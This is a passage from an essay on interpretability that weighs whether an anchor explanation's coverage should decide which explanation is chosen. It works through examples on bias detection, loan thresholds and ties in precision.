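Forbidding words also gives them a test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can change the label. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every explanation that passes their robustness test contains a protected word. This holds because, if a decision isn't biased, the list of all the unprotected words is itself an explanation that passes. In one example, a network's label for a review of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* depended on names in this way. A search for the largest anchor at 95% precision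 could return a rule without any names and miss the bias.

People also often ask why they got one result rather than another. Imagine a lender that refuses applicants who earn less than $20,000, sends those who earn between $20,000 and $40,000 to a loan officer, and approves everyone else. For an applicant who earns $15,000, the largest anchor for "refuse" is "income under $20,000". If she wants to know why she wasn't approved, a better answer is "income under $40,000". We can find it by merging "refuse" and "loan officer" into a single label before searching. Maximising coverage works well here, but someone must first decide which results to compare.

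The largest anchor can also have more conditions than a smaller one. The 45-year-old on $70,000 meets a rule with one condition that covers 40% of applicants, and a rule with two conditions that covers 48%. It's doubtful whether the extra 8% of applicants is worth the extra condition, especially since that condition is about age and she would have got the loan at any age.

### Should coverage only break ties?

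A defender could respond to these objections with a weaker claim, that coverage should be used only to choose between explanations that are equally precise and equally simple. Mullins's original argument requires little more than this, because it starts from the claim that all balls are equally simple and every anchor in the 2019 paper is perfect.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) points out that research favouring simple and broad explanations assumes that the explanations are true. Explanations of classifiers are often only approximations, so it makes sense to consider an anchor's precision before its coverage.

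Anchors rarely tie exactly in precision when we estimate it from samples, and treating small differences (say, up to 0.02) as ties can make our ranking of the anchors circular.

| Anchor | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.985 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Anchor B beats anchor A because their precisions count as equal and B is larger, and anchor C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's precision is 0.03 higher, too large a difference to count as equal, so the preferences form a circle. A fixed precision threshold avoids the circle, but it ignores differences in precision above the threshold, so a larger anchor can again win despite making more errors. Accepting only perfect anchors avoids both problems, if a program can inspect the model and prove that they are perfect.

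Always putting simplicity before coverage is harder to defend, because it would mean choosing a rule with one condition that covers 1% of applicants over a rule with two conditions that covers 48%. A more sensible approach is to set a maximum length that readers can handle and look for the largest anchor within it.

The case for coverage is strongest when one perfect anchor contains another and both use the same features. "Income at least $60,000" and "income at least $65,000" are equally precise and simple, but anyone who knows the first rule can deduce the second. Giving the larger anchor loses nothing, as long as the extra inputs can occur.

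When neither anchor contains the other, breaking ties by coverage can still select the wrong one. The tax office's 82-year-old client wondered about inheriting some shares and needed the rule about her age, although the rule about income was just as precise and short and covered 30 times as many clients. Choosing the anchor with higher coverage is a reasonable default when the office doesn't know what a client wants to find out. Once a client has asked a question, the office should look for the largest anchor among those that answer it.
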